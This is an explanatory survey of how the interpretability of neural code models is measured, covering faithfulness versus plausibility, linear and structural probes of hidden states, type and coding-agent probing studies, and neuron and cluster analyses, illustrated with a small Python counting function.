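# Measuring how interpretable neural models of source code are, and whether the measures track human understanding

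## Code models and what an interpretability score can be a score of

A code model is a neural network trained wholly or partly on source code. Code models range from small networks built for one task, such as suggesting a function's name, to the large language models behind coding assistants. Interpretability researchers try to find out which parts of a program affected a model's answer, what information about the program the model encodes, and whether a programmer can use an explanation of either. They have proposed many numerical scores for interpretability, but these measure rather different things, partly because the term has no settled meaning. Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, found no consensus on a precise definition, and researchers still use "interpretable" and "explainable" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes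 as contrasting terms.

### What goes in and what comes out

A six-line Python function is enough to show most of the machinery. It counts the items of a list that lie above a threshold:

```python
def count_above(items, limit):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        if item > limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

With the list `[3, 8, 5, 9]` and a limit of 4, it returns 3.

A few tasks recur in the research. In summarisation the model receives the function and writes a sentence about it, such as "Counts the items greater than a limit." In method naming, researchers blank out the name on line 1 and the model proposes one. In repair the model receives a faulty version, say with `<` in place of `>`, and returns a corrected one. In vulnerability detection the model gives a yes or no, or a probability, for whether a piece of code has a security flaw. The correct answer is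 no for the counting function and yes for a C function that copies user input into a fixed-size buffer without checking the input's length. In generation the model writes code from a description, or continues a function from its first lines, which programmers call completion. Code search, type inference and translation between programming languages are also common.

The form of a model's output affects what there is to explain. A vulnerability detector produces one number, while a generator produces one token (the unit of text a model reads or writes) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. Even a short function therefore involves dozens of separate predictions, and each could have a different explanation.

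### Tokens, trees, data flow and what the network holds

Compilers and code models both begin by splitting text into tokens, but a compiler follows the grammar, while a language model's tokenizer relies on character sequences it has learned are frequent. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `x+1`, which is always three tokens to a compiler, with or without spaces. A language model's tokenizer may split `count_above` into two pieces, and may fuse the closing bracket, the colon and the line break at the end of line 1 into a single token. Such fusions are common: in the samples behind *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), punctuation fell in the middle of a longer token at least half the time for every tokenizer except Gemma's, where the rate was 17%.

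The way a name is split into tokens can change a model's output. When Li and colleagues put a space after the dot in `.factorial`, which doesn't change what the program does, the tokens changed from `.factor` and `ial` to a dot and a whole word, and the model's translation of the program went from wrong to right. Over all their rewrites, the strongest model they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, flipped between correct and incorrect on about 6% of the altered inputs. Splitting also complicates measurement. A programmer thinks of a variable as one unit, but the model may process its name as several tokens, so anyone who reports a score for a variable has to decide how to combine the scores of its tokens.

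After cutting up the text, a compiler's parser builds a syntax tree, which shows which statements and expressions contain which. For the counting function it looks roughly like this:

```
function count_above
├─ parameters: items, limit
├─ assignment: total = 0
├─ for: item in items
│   └─ if: item > limit
│       └─ update: total += 1
└─ return: total
```

Data flow is a different structure over the same program, linking each use of a variable to the places its value could have come from. The `total` on line 6 may carry the value set on line 2 (if no item passed the test) or the one last written on line 5, and line 5 reads a value from line 2 or from its own previous run. The `limit` on line 4 comes only from the parameter on line 1. Most code models receive plain text and have to recover both structures from it, if they recover them at all. A few also receive structural information; GraphCodeBERT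 (2020), for example, takes data flow as an extra input.

Most current code models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from its previous value and the vectors of other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. If the counting function is 40 tokens long and the model has 32 layers, one pass over the function produces 1,280 hidden states, each typically containing thousands of numbers.

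Where researchers read the states makes a large difference. In a model that generates text from left to right, each token draws only on what came before, so the state at `total` on line 2 cannot contain anything about the loop below it. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* when they tested whether hidden states reflect an edit that changes what a variable does. They used probes, small models trained to predict a program property from hidden states while the code model stays fixed. At one of the layers they examined, probes on the state at the variable itself ranked the original above the edited version 50–59% of the time, where chance is 50%. Probes on the state at a reference to the variable, which they inserted after the statement, did so 86–92% of the time.

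Attention weights govern how much each token draws from the others. A transformer layer has several attention heads, and in each head the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the head computes from the hidden states of the two tokens. The weights from one token sum to 1. The head then mixes a further set of vectors $v_j$, one per token, in those proportions, and the layer uses the mixture to update token $i$. If a head at the last `total` gives weight 0.6 to the `total` on line 5, then that token's vector enters the mixture with a share of 0.6. This is easy to over-read. A large weight on a token whose $v_j$ is close to zero contributes almost nothing, and later layers may ignore what a head passed on.

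### The model, the method and the single explanation

A number labelled "interpretability" may describe the model. For example, Palacio and colleagues estimate how much a change in some property, such as whether the input code is buggy, alters a model's prediction performance after controlling for other factors, such as code length. Across ten models, buggy input correlated strongly with performance but did not appear to affect it. This result describes how the models behave over a whole dataset and does not explain any particular prediction.

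Other scores grade a method for producing explanations rather than the model being explained. Many such methods produce attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. SHAP, a well-known method, runs the model on many subsets of the input and averages how much each part changes the result when added. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built FeatureSHAP, a variant that works on larger units, such as a method signature or one stated requirement. To test it, they inserted extra text into prompts, kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same, and checked how much credit FeatureSHAP gave the inserted text. It gave almost none, and did better than random attributions and attributions written by a language model. However, a method could pass this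 test and still divide the credit wrongly among the parts of the input that do affect the output.

A score can also apply to a single explanation. Suppose an attribution method highlights `item > limit` as the reason for one summary of the counting function. Even if the method has a good average score, it may be wrong in this case. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should grade explanations by their degree of accuracy. A method may be accurate enough for one model and task but not another, or only within one region of inputs, or only for one input. They doubted that any method would be strictly accurate everywhere, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information.

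These objects are easy to confuse. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2025) extracted, for each predicted token, a small set of input tokens sufficient to produce it, then compared these sets with the reasons that human developers gave. The overlap (tokens in both sets divided by tokens in either) was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation, and they concluded that the model's reasoning is out of line with that of developers. That may be true, but the low overlap could also come from the method, which adds tokens greedily because finding the best set is intractable, or from the extra training on inputs with missing words that they gave both models so that the method would work. The score depends on both the model and the method, so it cannot show by itself how much each contributed to the low overlap.

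### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what drives the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people or matches the reasons they would have given. Jacovi and Goldberg did the most to separate the two properties. Their worst case was a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a model predicted that a defendant will reoffend. Neither property depends on the model being right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer and still explain faithfully how it reached it.

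The counting function shows how the two come apart. Suppose a model summarises it as "Counts the items greater than a limit," and an explanation attributes the summary to the comparison on line 4 and the update on line 5, with nothing for the names. Any programmer would nod, since that is where the counting happens. Now rename everything and leave the rest alone:

```python
def average_price(orders, tax):
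    price = 0
    for order in orders:
        if order > tax:
            price += 1
    return price
```

The program still does the same thing as before. If the model now writes "Computes the average price of orders after tax," its summary depended on the names, and an explanation that attributed none of the summary to them was plausible but unfaithful. The original output could not have revealed this, because in well-written code the names and the logic suggest the same summary.

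The model in this example is invented, but the behaviour is well documented. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave models a program with two descriptions, its own and that of an unrelated program, and asked which one fitted. GPT-3.5-turbo chose correctly 92.84% of the time. When the code used names from the unrelated program, its accuracy fell to 52.39%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 each lost between 20 and 26 percentage points.

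Two of their other results limit this conclusion. With neutral placeholders such as `var0`, those three models did about as well as with the original names, so they could evidently work from the structure when the names didn't contradict it. A tester who had used placeholders instead of misleading names might therefore have found no fault with the explanation above. Renaming a variable also made little difference when the task was to identify its type and the surrounding code determined the answer. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

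Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because someone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. People can judge only whether it is plausible. By that argument, when Vitale and colleagues asked 37 practitioners to judge the faithfulness of FeatureSHAP's explanations, the answers measured how convincing the explanations were, and the evidence on faithfulness has to come from the inserted-text test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation. One standard check is to randomise the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes, since a method that produces the same explanation afterwards was not explaining the model.

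Simulatability takes a different route. It is how well a person who has been given an explanation can predict what the model will do. The usual measure compares predictions with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

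If observers predict 70% of a model's answers without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 0.3. When 18 language models explained their own answers, the normalised gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The questions were about topics such as medical records and incomes, not code. The observers were also language models, so the result shows that the explanations contain predictive information, but not whether a person would extract it.

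Mayne and colleagues treat this gain as a measure of faithfulness, but it can fail to reflect faithfulness, depending on which inputs are used to test the observer. Someone told that a model "summarises what the loop computes" will predict its summaries well on ordinary, well-named code, even if the model relies mostly on the names. The explanation fails only when the test includes functions like `average_price`.

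### Exact answers about the program, none about the reasons

Code has one large advantage over prose for this research, which is that software can supply correct labels and check edits. Linguists disagree about how to analyse a sentence, but a parser returns the same tree for `count_above` every time. An interpreter gives the value of `total` after each item of `[3, 8, 5, 9]` as 0, 1, 2, 3, so a researcher who wants to know whether hidden states carry that value can generate as many correct labels as the experiment needs. Software can also check that an edit preserves a program's meaning, a guarantee that isn't available for a paraphrase of English. Shen and colleagues confirmed that the syntax trees before and after renaming were identical apart from the names, and excluded cases where a name can affect what the program does.

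Labels become less exact as the property depends less on grammar and more on what programmers have in mind. Vasson and colleagues used eleven roles that variables play, drawn from the psychology of programming. In the counting function, `limit` is a "fixed value" and `item` is a "most-recent holder." `total` is harder to classify. It moves through 0, 1, 2 and so on, which suits a "stepper," but whether it moves depends on the data, which sounds more like a "gatherer." They wrote rules that labelled about 1.7 million variables without reference to any model. When people checked a sample of 660, label quality varied substantially between roles.

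None of this shows why the model produced its output. A network that tracks the comparison in `count_above` would be expected to summarize the function correctly, but so would one that reads the function's name. As Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) write in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, there is no established ground truth for interpretability in code models.

Researchers have used four kinds of proxy for interpretability. Some score a model by whether a probe can read program properties, such as the syntax tree, from its hidden states. Some score an explanation by how well it predicts the model's behaviour, especially when the input changes. Some compare models with people by checking whether a model attends to the tokens that programmers look at or mark as important. Others test whether programmers can use the explanations they are given. These approaches have three possible problems.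 A probe may recover information that the model never uses. Different measures may give conflicting results for the same model, in which case they cannot all be measuring the same thing. And attending to the same tokens as programmers may be neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding the program.

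## Scoring a model by the program properties its internal states reveal

If a very simple classifier (a probe) can recover the syntax tree, the types or the data flow from the hidden states of a model trained on plain text, then training has organised those states around concepts that people already use. The probe turns a hidden state, which is a list of unlabelled numbers, into a statement that anyone can check against the code, such as "`limit` is one side of a comparison". Probes can also test for properties that never appear in the model's output. For example, a coding agent may write nothing about whether the program it is editing still compiles, but a probe might be able to estimate this from the hidden states while the agent works.

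The argument is good as long as the classifier computes little of the answer itself and the token's text doesn't already make the answer obvious.

### How to train a probe

Suppose the property is the syntactic role of each token. In `count_above`, `limit` occurs twice, as a parameter on line 1 and as one side of a comparison on line 4. A parser labels the role of every token in, say, 10,000 functions. The researcher freezes the code model's weights, runs the model over all the functions and saves the hidden state of each token at each layer. If the tokenizer has split a name into pieces, researchers usually average the hidden states of the pieces.

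The next step is to train a separate linear classifier for each layer on most of the functions and test it on the rest. For a yes-or-no property the classifier computes

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state. Training adjusts only the vector $w$ and the number $b$. The classifier can do no more than weight the numbers in $h$ and add them up, so if it succeeds, the property corresponds roughly to a single direction in the space of hidden states. With twenty possible roles there is one such vector per role. For CodeBERT (2020), whose hidden states contain 768 numbers, that makes 15,380 adjustable values, against about 125 million in the model itself.

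Researchers keep the probe this small because the model's hidden states for a whole function probably contain enough information to reconstruct the function's text. A powerful enough probe could learn to parse the function itself, and its accuracy would then measure the probe's parsing ability rather than the model's.

The result is a curve of accuracy by layer, which means little without a baseline. Guessing among twenty equally common roles gives 5% accuracy, but assigning each word its most common role does much better, since words like `for` and `return` hardly ever change roles. When Troshin and Chirkova (2022) predicted a token's position in the syntax tree in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, their baseline picked the most common position for each word piece. When they predicted the depth of a whole function's tree, their baseline was a regression on the function's length,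 because longer functions tend to have deeper trees. Other studies compare against an untrained copy of the model or a model trained only on English.

### Distances in the syntax tree

A probe that labels tokens one at a time can't show whether the hidden states contain the tree as a whole. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which they designed for English sentences, addresses this by predicting distances. It learns a matrix $B$ such that, for every pair of tokens,

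$$\lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert^2 \approx d(i, j)$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of edges on the path between the two tokens in the tree.

For the counting function, take the tree drawn earlier and attach each token to the node that mentions it. Two of the distances are then:

```
item (line 4) - if - limit (line 4)                                        2 edges
total (line 5) - update - if - for - function - return - total (line 6)    6 edges
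```

A real parser adds more nodes, such as a separate one for the comparison, so its counts would be somewhat higher. The probe succeeds on these two pairs if the projected vectors for `item` and `limit` are about 1.41 apart (the square root of 2) and those for the two `total` tokens are about 2.45 apart (the square root of 6).

Squaring the distances allows a tree to fit into ordinary space. If each edge has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and crossing an edge means moving one unit in that direction, then a path of six edges ends $\sqrt{6}$ units from where it began, by Pythagoras. The squared distance therefore equals the number of edges. Unsquared distances could not match a branching tree exactly.

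Wan and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, brought the idea to code. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, describe the method as taking the hidden states of two tokens at a given layer and training a matrix to reproduce the distance between the tokens in the syntax tree. Wan and colleagues also built trees from the hidden states without training a probe, but these trees had no labels. Such a tree can show that `item`, `>` and `limit` belong together, but not that they form a comparison.

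*AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) aims to recover the labels as well. Its method rewrites the tree as a few short lists that a probe can predict. The update on line 5, `total += 1`, has three tokens. The method first makes the tree binary by adding an unnamed node that holds `+=` and `1`. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, it then records the height of the lowest node containing both, which is 2 for `total` and `+=`, and 1 for `+=` and `1`. The larger number marks the higher split, so the list (2, 1) is enough to rebuild the shape by separating `total` from the other two tokens, then separating those two. Further lists hold the node names. The probe projects the hidden states onto a smaller subspace and predicts all the lists from that projection.

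They found such a subspace in all five models they tested, on Python, JavaScript and Go. The middle layers held most of the information about the syntax tree, and the subspace had far fewer dimensions than the full hidden state. They concluded that the models use a small part of their representation for syntax. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that syntax can be recovered from a small part of the representation.

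Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, object to tree distance altogether. They argue first that distances between hidden states don't match distances in the tree. In a small function they ran through CodeBERT, the variable `a` in a condition was 85.45 from the `b` beside it and only 65.78 from another `a` in the return statement, although `b` was two edges away and the other `a` four. This objection doesn't really apply to the structural probe, which requires distances to match only after a learned projection. Their other objection seems right insofar as the number of edges is a poor guide to how closely two tokens are related. In another example, one parameter is four edges from both a second parameter and the word `return`, though the two parameters have more in common. In the counting function, the two `total` tokens are six edges apart even though line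 6 may return the value that line 5 wrote. A high score on tree distance shows that hidden states reflect the layout of the parser's tree, which may be quite different from the relations a programmer follows through the code.

### What the probes of 2021 to 2024 recovered

The first probing studies covered models that are tiny by current standards, mostly between 60 and 400 million parameters, so their numbers are out of date. The patterns in those numbers are still informative, partly because the studies used such different baselines.

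In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) trained linear probes for four properties of Java code, with 10,000 balanced examples for each. They compared three code models with BERT, which was trained on English text.

| Property | Classes | Guessing | BERT | Best code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the code, in bands | 5 | 20% | 76.05% | 71.10% |
| Type of syntax-tree node | 20 | 5% | 89.90% | 92.55% |
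| Cyclomatic complexity (number of independent paths through the code) | 10 | 10% | 42.65% | 46.70% |
| Whether a type name is valid | 2 | 50% | 86.85% | 97.20% |

Every score is well above guessing, but BERT, a model of English, came within three points of the best code model on syntax and beat all three code models on length. Karmakar and Robbes thought it most likely that the code models had encoded these properties less effectively than expected. The tasks may also have been easy to solve from the surface of the text, in which case the 92.55% would be weak evidence of how a model represents syntax. *INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023) extended the work to 15 tasks and eight code models, and BERT was again competitive on some of the tasks.

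The only large gap is on type names, where GraphCodeBERT, which takes data flow as an extra input, did best. With just 100 training examples, its probe did better than BERT's did with 10,000. Karmakar and Robbes class this task as a test of semantics. But they made the invalid examples by swapping neighbouring letters in names such as `int`, so a model that detects misspelt keywords well would pass without representing anything about types.

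Troshin and Chirkova's eight tasks are harder to pass in this way. Two are about syntax. Others involve predicting whether a variable is in scope at a given line, whether data flows between two tokens, whether one variable has been swapped for another, and the appropriate name for a variable replaced by a placeholder. Probes on the code models did better than the baselines on all of these, and better than probes on BERT. Replacing the identifiers made little difference, except on the naming task, while hiding the punctuation lowered performance on almost all the tasks. The probes therefore don't seem to have relied much on names for these properties. This is perhaps surprising, because misleading names strongly affected the answers of the larger models that Shen and colleagues tested. It suggests that a model can carry structural information and still base its answers on names.

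The probes barely beat a baseline based on word counts on the last two tasks, which were telling correct from incorrect solutions to a single competition problem and predicting whether developers had rated a function as readable. Troshin and Chirkova concluded that the models lack a deeper semantic understanding. They may be right, but these two tasks also had by far the smallest datasets, with 934 solutions and 200 rated functions, compared with 10,000 Java functions for the other tasks. A linear probe on states of about 768 numbers can easily overfit 200 examples, so the probes could have missed a real signal.

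Ma and colleagues replaced tree distance with four questions about pairs of code fragments: whether they belong to the same small part of the syntax tree, whether one controls if the other runs, whether one uses a value the other produced, and whether one can run immediately after the other. They report Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Scores on the syntax question were above 0.7 at the best layers. In CodeBERT, scores on the two dependency questions were above 0.6, although nothing in its training had involved data flow. Scores were generally lowest on the question about execution order. The probe was a small neural network instead of a linear classifier, which makes it harder to tell how much of a score comes from the probe rather than the model being tested.

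In their 2024 revision, Ma and colleagues added three larger models, including StarCoder and CodeLlama, and found no great advantage over the small ones. This makes it harder to treat probe accuracy as a measure of understanding, because CodeLlama can write working functions while CodeBERT doesn't generate code. They suggest that the larger models do represent these properties but in a less accessible form, and they accept that how easily a probe can read a property is not directly related to how well the model performs.

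The studies also disagree about which layers encode syntax. Hernández López and colleagues found it in the middle layers, as did Shi and colleagues, who found token types in lower layers and structural properties in higher ones. Ma and colleagues found that relations between tokens were clearest in layers 2 to 4 of 12, while the role of a single token became clearer with depth, peaking around layer 10 in the best model. The studies used "syntax" to mean different things, so a claim that a model "encodes syntax in its middle layers" needs to specify the task.

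*DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) examines four much smaller, single-task networks, two that detect duplicated code and two that summarise code. Unlike the models above, they receive a syntax tree or a control-flow graph (a map of which statement can run after which) as input, so that structure is available to them. The probes were trained to predict each node's position, connections and label. For one of the duplicate detectors, AST-NN, accuracy was between 8% and 9% on all three. One summariser reached about 14% and the other between 28% and 42%. Majdinasab and colleagues compare these results with figures above 80% for probes of larger language models, though those probes had different targets.

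The exception was FuncGNN, the other duplicate detector, where the probe recovered the connections between nodes with 98.5% accuracy but positions and labels only about 40% of the time. FuncGNN estimates how many edits would turn one control-flow graph into another, a task that depends heavily on the connections between nodes. When Majdinasab and colleagues asked for less detail, such as whether a node has any children, accuracy for AST-NN rose to between 97% and 99%. That question has only two possible answers and their results table gives no baseline for it, so the rise is hard to interpret. Still, these networks perform well on their tasks even though a probe can't recover a full syntax tree from them, so a low probing score doesn't show that a model performs its task badly.

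### Types and coding agents in 2026

Recent work studies larger models and properties that are less explicit in the text. For *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) generated the same 90,000 programs in Java, in Python with type annotations and in Python without them. Each program defines two functions and then calls one of them, with the distinguishing letter of its name left blank. In one example, `f_a` returns `x + 1`, `f_b` returns `len(xs)`, and the call passes the number 30328, so only `f_a` fits. Linear probes read the hidden state just before the model fills the blank.

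The table shows results for SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, when the probe is trained and tested on the same kind of code. The scores give selectivity in percentage points, which is a probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on the same task with random labels.

| What the probe predicts | Highest possible | Java | Python with annotations | Python without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which function fits | 50 | 47 | 43 | 4 |
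| Type of the argument | 87.5 | 87 | 86 | 85 |
| Type of the result | 87.5 | 83 | 79 | 40 |

The argument's type is almost perfectly readable everywhere, but in the example above the value 30328 also shows that it is an integer. Java code gives the result's type just before the call, as in `int y = f_`, and the annotated Python appears to do the same. The model has to infer the result's type from the bodies of the two functions only in plain Python, where the score falls to 40. That is close to the 37.5 that a probe would score if it could tell what each function returns but not which one fits, and so was right about half the time. CodeLlama, with 7 billion parameters, shows the same pattern, with 12 for the function and 44 for the result. These models clearly carry type information that is written down or visible in a value, but the evidence that they carry types they would have to infer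 is much weaker.

The strongest evidence for an organised representation comes from testing a probe on a language it wasn't trained on. A probe trained to recognise argument types in unannotated Python scored 73 on Java with SantaCoder and 47 with CodeLlama. Gorgone and Carcassi randomised names and values separately in each language, so the probe could not have relied on shared words. The hidden states must therefore represent types such as "integer" or "list of strings" in partly similar ways in both languages. The representation still depends partly on variable names. When every variable had the name of a wrong type, scores for argument type in unannotated Python fell from 85 to 76 for SantaCoder and from 84 to 61 for CodeLlama.

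They also report that their first set-up for CodeLlama accidentally split the marker for the blank into four tokens. Correcting this raised the probe's accuracy without any change to the model, which shows how sensitive such numbers can be to mistakes in the set-up.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, extended probing from short, fixed programs to codebases that an agent is editing. They ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, as agents on 1,231 tasks from real codebases, which gave 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps. After each edit they tested the program for four properties: whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes all the tests for the task, whether fewer tests fail than at the start, and whether a test that used to pass now fails. They then trained linear probes to predict these properties from the models'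 hidden states, with no task appearing in both the training and test data.

The scores are AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For passing all the tests, the best layer reached 0.83 with Qwen and 0.73 with Laguna. The scores were similar for having fewer failures, and somewhat lower with Qwen for breaking a test. For these three properties, the middle layers did clearly better than the first. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 0.5. Probes for whether the code parses stayed below 0.6 on one benchmark, where more than 92% of the versions parsed. On the other benchmark, which mixes several programming languages, the best score was 0.78, but the first layer already reached 0.76, so most of that signal probably comes from surface cues such as the programming language.

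Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the program's state some number of steps later. With Laguna, the AUC for predicting whether the program passes all the tests fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on one benchmark, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on the other. They interpret this as a "programming horizon", meaning that the hidden states contain information about edits the agent has not yet made.

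Shuffled labels do not rule out some simpler explanations. The agents make a median of only two edits per run, so the program is often unchanged 25 steps later. Hidden states may also reflect how hard the task is, which would help predict success at any distance and would be consistent with the scores of 0.52 and 0.60 that remain at 50 steps. Even the result for the current program has a similar problem. The agent can't have fixed or broken any test before its first edit, so a probe that detected only whether editing had begun would beat chance on three of the four properties. A stronger test would compare versions of the program after the same number of edits to the same task. Silva and colleagues say that their probes can't show whether the agent uses this information, and that finding out would require altering the hidden states and seeing whether the edits change.

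### Whose terms these are

The case for probing was that hidden states are organised by concepts people already have. In most of these studies, the concepts come from compilers and program analysis. Shi and colleagues modelled their tasks on the stages of compilation, and Ma and colleagues chose their graphs because these are core concepts in program analysis. Programmers know many of these concepts, but that doesn't mean they think with them. Few people reading `count_above` would work out its cyclomatic complexity, and probably nobody would count the edges between its tokens.

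Karmakar and Robbes in 2021, Gorgone and Carcassi, and Silva and colleagues all took their labels from software, and none asked programmers whether they reason with those properties. Troshin and Chirkova's readability task used developers' judgements, but the developers rated code and did not say how they understood it. The variable roles that Vasson and colleagues used are more likely to reflect how programmers reason, because they come from research on how programmers think.

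Probes are best at recovering node types, the types of visible values, and which tokens belong together, all of which a programmer can see at a glance. They do much worse on whether a solution is correct, what order statements run in, or what type an unannotated function returns, which are closer to what someone reading unfamiliar code is trying to find out. The main exception is the agent study, where probes scored fairly well on whether a program passes its tests, but it is also the study where it is least clear what the probe detected.

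## Whether neurons, clusters and sparse features match concepts people recognise

A probe can find only the properties that a researcher has thought to label. An alternative is to start with units taken from the model, see what each one responds to, and then ask whether it matches a concept programmers recognise. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, argue for this order because probing builds in assumptions about what a model should encode. Their method, CoCoA, found a group of hidden states that a parser for one language has no label for, made up of keywords that begin a function in different languages, such as `function` in JavaScript and `def` in Python.

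Neurons, clusters and sparse features come without names, so someone has to describe each one. The resulting score depends heavily on who writes the description and how strictly they test it.

### Ranking neurons and removing duplicates

The most obvious unit is the neuron, a single number in a hidden state or inside a layer. Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, examined seven models about the size of CodeBERT, each with 9,984 neurons (768 at the input and 768 at each of 12 layers). For each task, they trained a linear probe on all the neurons, then looked for the smallest set that performed as well. They first dropped the layers the probe didn't need. They then computed the correlation $r$ between every pair of remaining neurons, grouped neurons for which $1 - |r|$ was small, and kept one from each group. Finally, they ranked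 the remaining neurons by the size of their weights in the probe and kept only the highest-ranked.

The CodeBERT results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that are flagged) and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | All 9,984 neurons | Neurons kept | Score with those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of a token | 88.6% | 299 | 90.1% |
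| Detecting defects | 64.0% | 99 | 65.2% |
| Detecting duplicated code (F1) | 0.805 | 19 | 0.798 |
| Code search | 54.1% | 399 | 53.8% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that over 95% of the neurons are redundant for these tasks. But they removed neurons from the probe's input and left the model intact, so they showed only that the probe can do without them. The result is also less surprising for the last three tasks because they had already fine-tuned the models on them, which trains a model to gather the answer into the state that the probe reads. And in code search, which has two possible answers, accuracy had little room to fall.

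They controlled for memorisation more carefully than most. When they gave each word a random class, the CodeBERT probe still got 77% right, because the same words appeared in the training and test data. After they removed tokens such as `=` and brackets, whose class never changes, this accuracy fell to 15%, and selectivity rose from 22 to 71 points. They found some important neurons for numbers and others for strings, but "number" and "string" were two of the six classes they had given the probe. This kind of analysis can therefore locate only concepts that researchers specify in advance.

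Yin and colleagues looked for neurons specific to one programming language in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Their score for neuron $n$ and language $L$ is

$$\text{PLS}(n, L) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in D_L}\left[\, |a_n(s)| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\right| \,\right]$$

where $a_n(s)$ is the neuron's activation on code sample $s$, $\mathcal{L}(s)$ is the model's prediction error on that sample, and the average runs over samples in the language. A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active and if a small change to it would alter the error. They counted a neuron as specific to a language if its score there was at least 1.5 times its next-best score and among the top 1% overall. Fewer than 0.7% of Llama's neurons qualified, though the 1% cut-off guarantees a small share. Python had 4,656 and Go had 315.

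Switching off one language's neurons sharply reduced the model's success at writing that language and had little effect on the others. In the same test, the labels assigned by LAPE, an older method designed for natural languages, did not match the neurons' effects. LAPE labels neurons by how their activations vary between languages, without measuring their effect on the output. When Yin and colleagues switched off LAPE's "Java" neurons, Llama's success on Java problems rose slightly, from 49.4% to 51.5%. Switching off the "Python" neurons lowered success by 3.6 points on Python and 14.9 on JavaScript.

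Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a neuron that is active on Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. If so, individual neurons are the wrong units to match with concepts.

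### Clustering hidden states

CoCoA uses groups of similar hidden states. Sharma and colleagues ran 30,000 programs through CodeBERT and two other models and discarded tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as `int` and `;`, because they would have dominated the groups. They then sorted the remaining hidden states into 350 clusters with K-means, which assigns each state to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

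They first compared the clusters with labels from a parser, counting a cluster as labelled if at least 90% of its tokens shared one syntactic label. In CodeBERT's last layer, 328 of the 350 clusters met this threshold, and 314 still did at 95%. But only 36 different labels cover all of them, so many clusters must share a label. A cluster containing only variable names is labelled "identifier" even if the names' spelling is what distinguishes it from other clusters. One cluster contained names such as `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`, and in about 31% of clusters most tokens had a common suffix.

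For labels closer to meaning, computer science students described 500 clusters by hand, and GPT-4o then wrote descriptions from the tokens and the code around them. An expert rated 95.8% of GPT-4o's labels acceptable and preferred 83.2% of its semantic tags to the students'. With only one annotator, there is no measure of agreement. The expert judged whether the labels sounded right but didn't use them to predict anything, so the 95.8% measures plausibility.

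Three researchers then judged whether the clusters helped to explain a model's guess about which programming language a program was in. The most influential token alone was enough to explain the guess in 24.3% of cases, and the cluster helped in a further 37.0%. For example, a `<` might belong to a cluster of opening tags in PHP rather than a cluster of comparisons. The three researchers agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.577 for the token question and 0.525 for the cluster question, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But they also saw a language model's text about whether the cluster helped, which could have influenced them.

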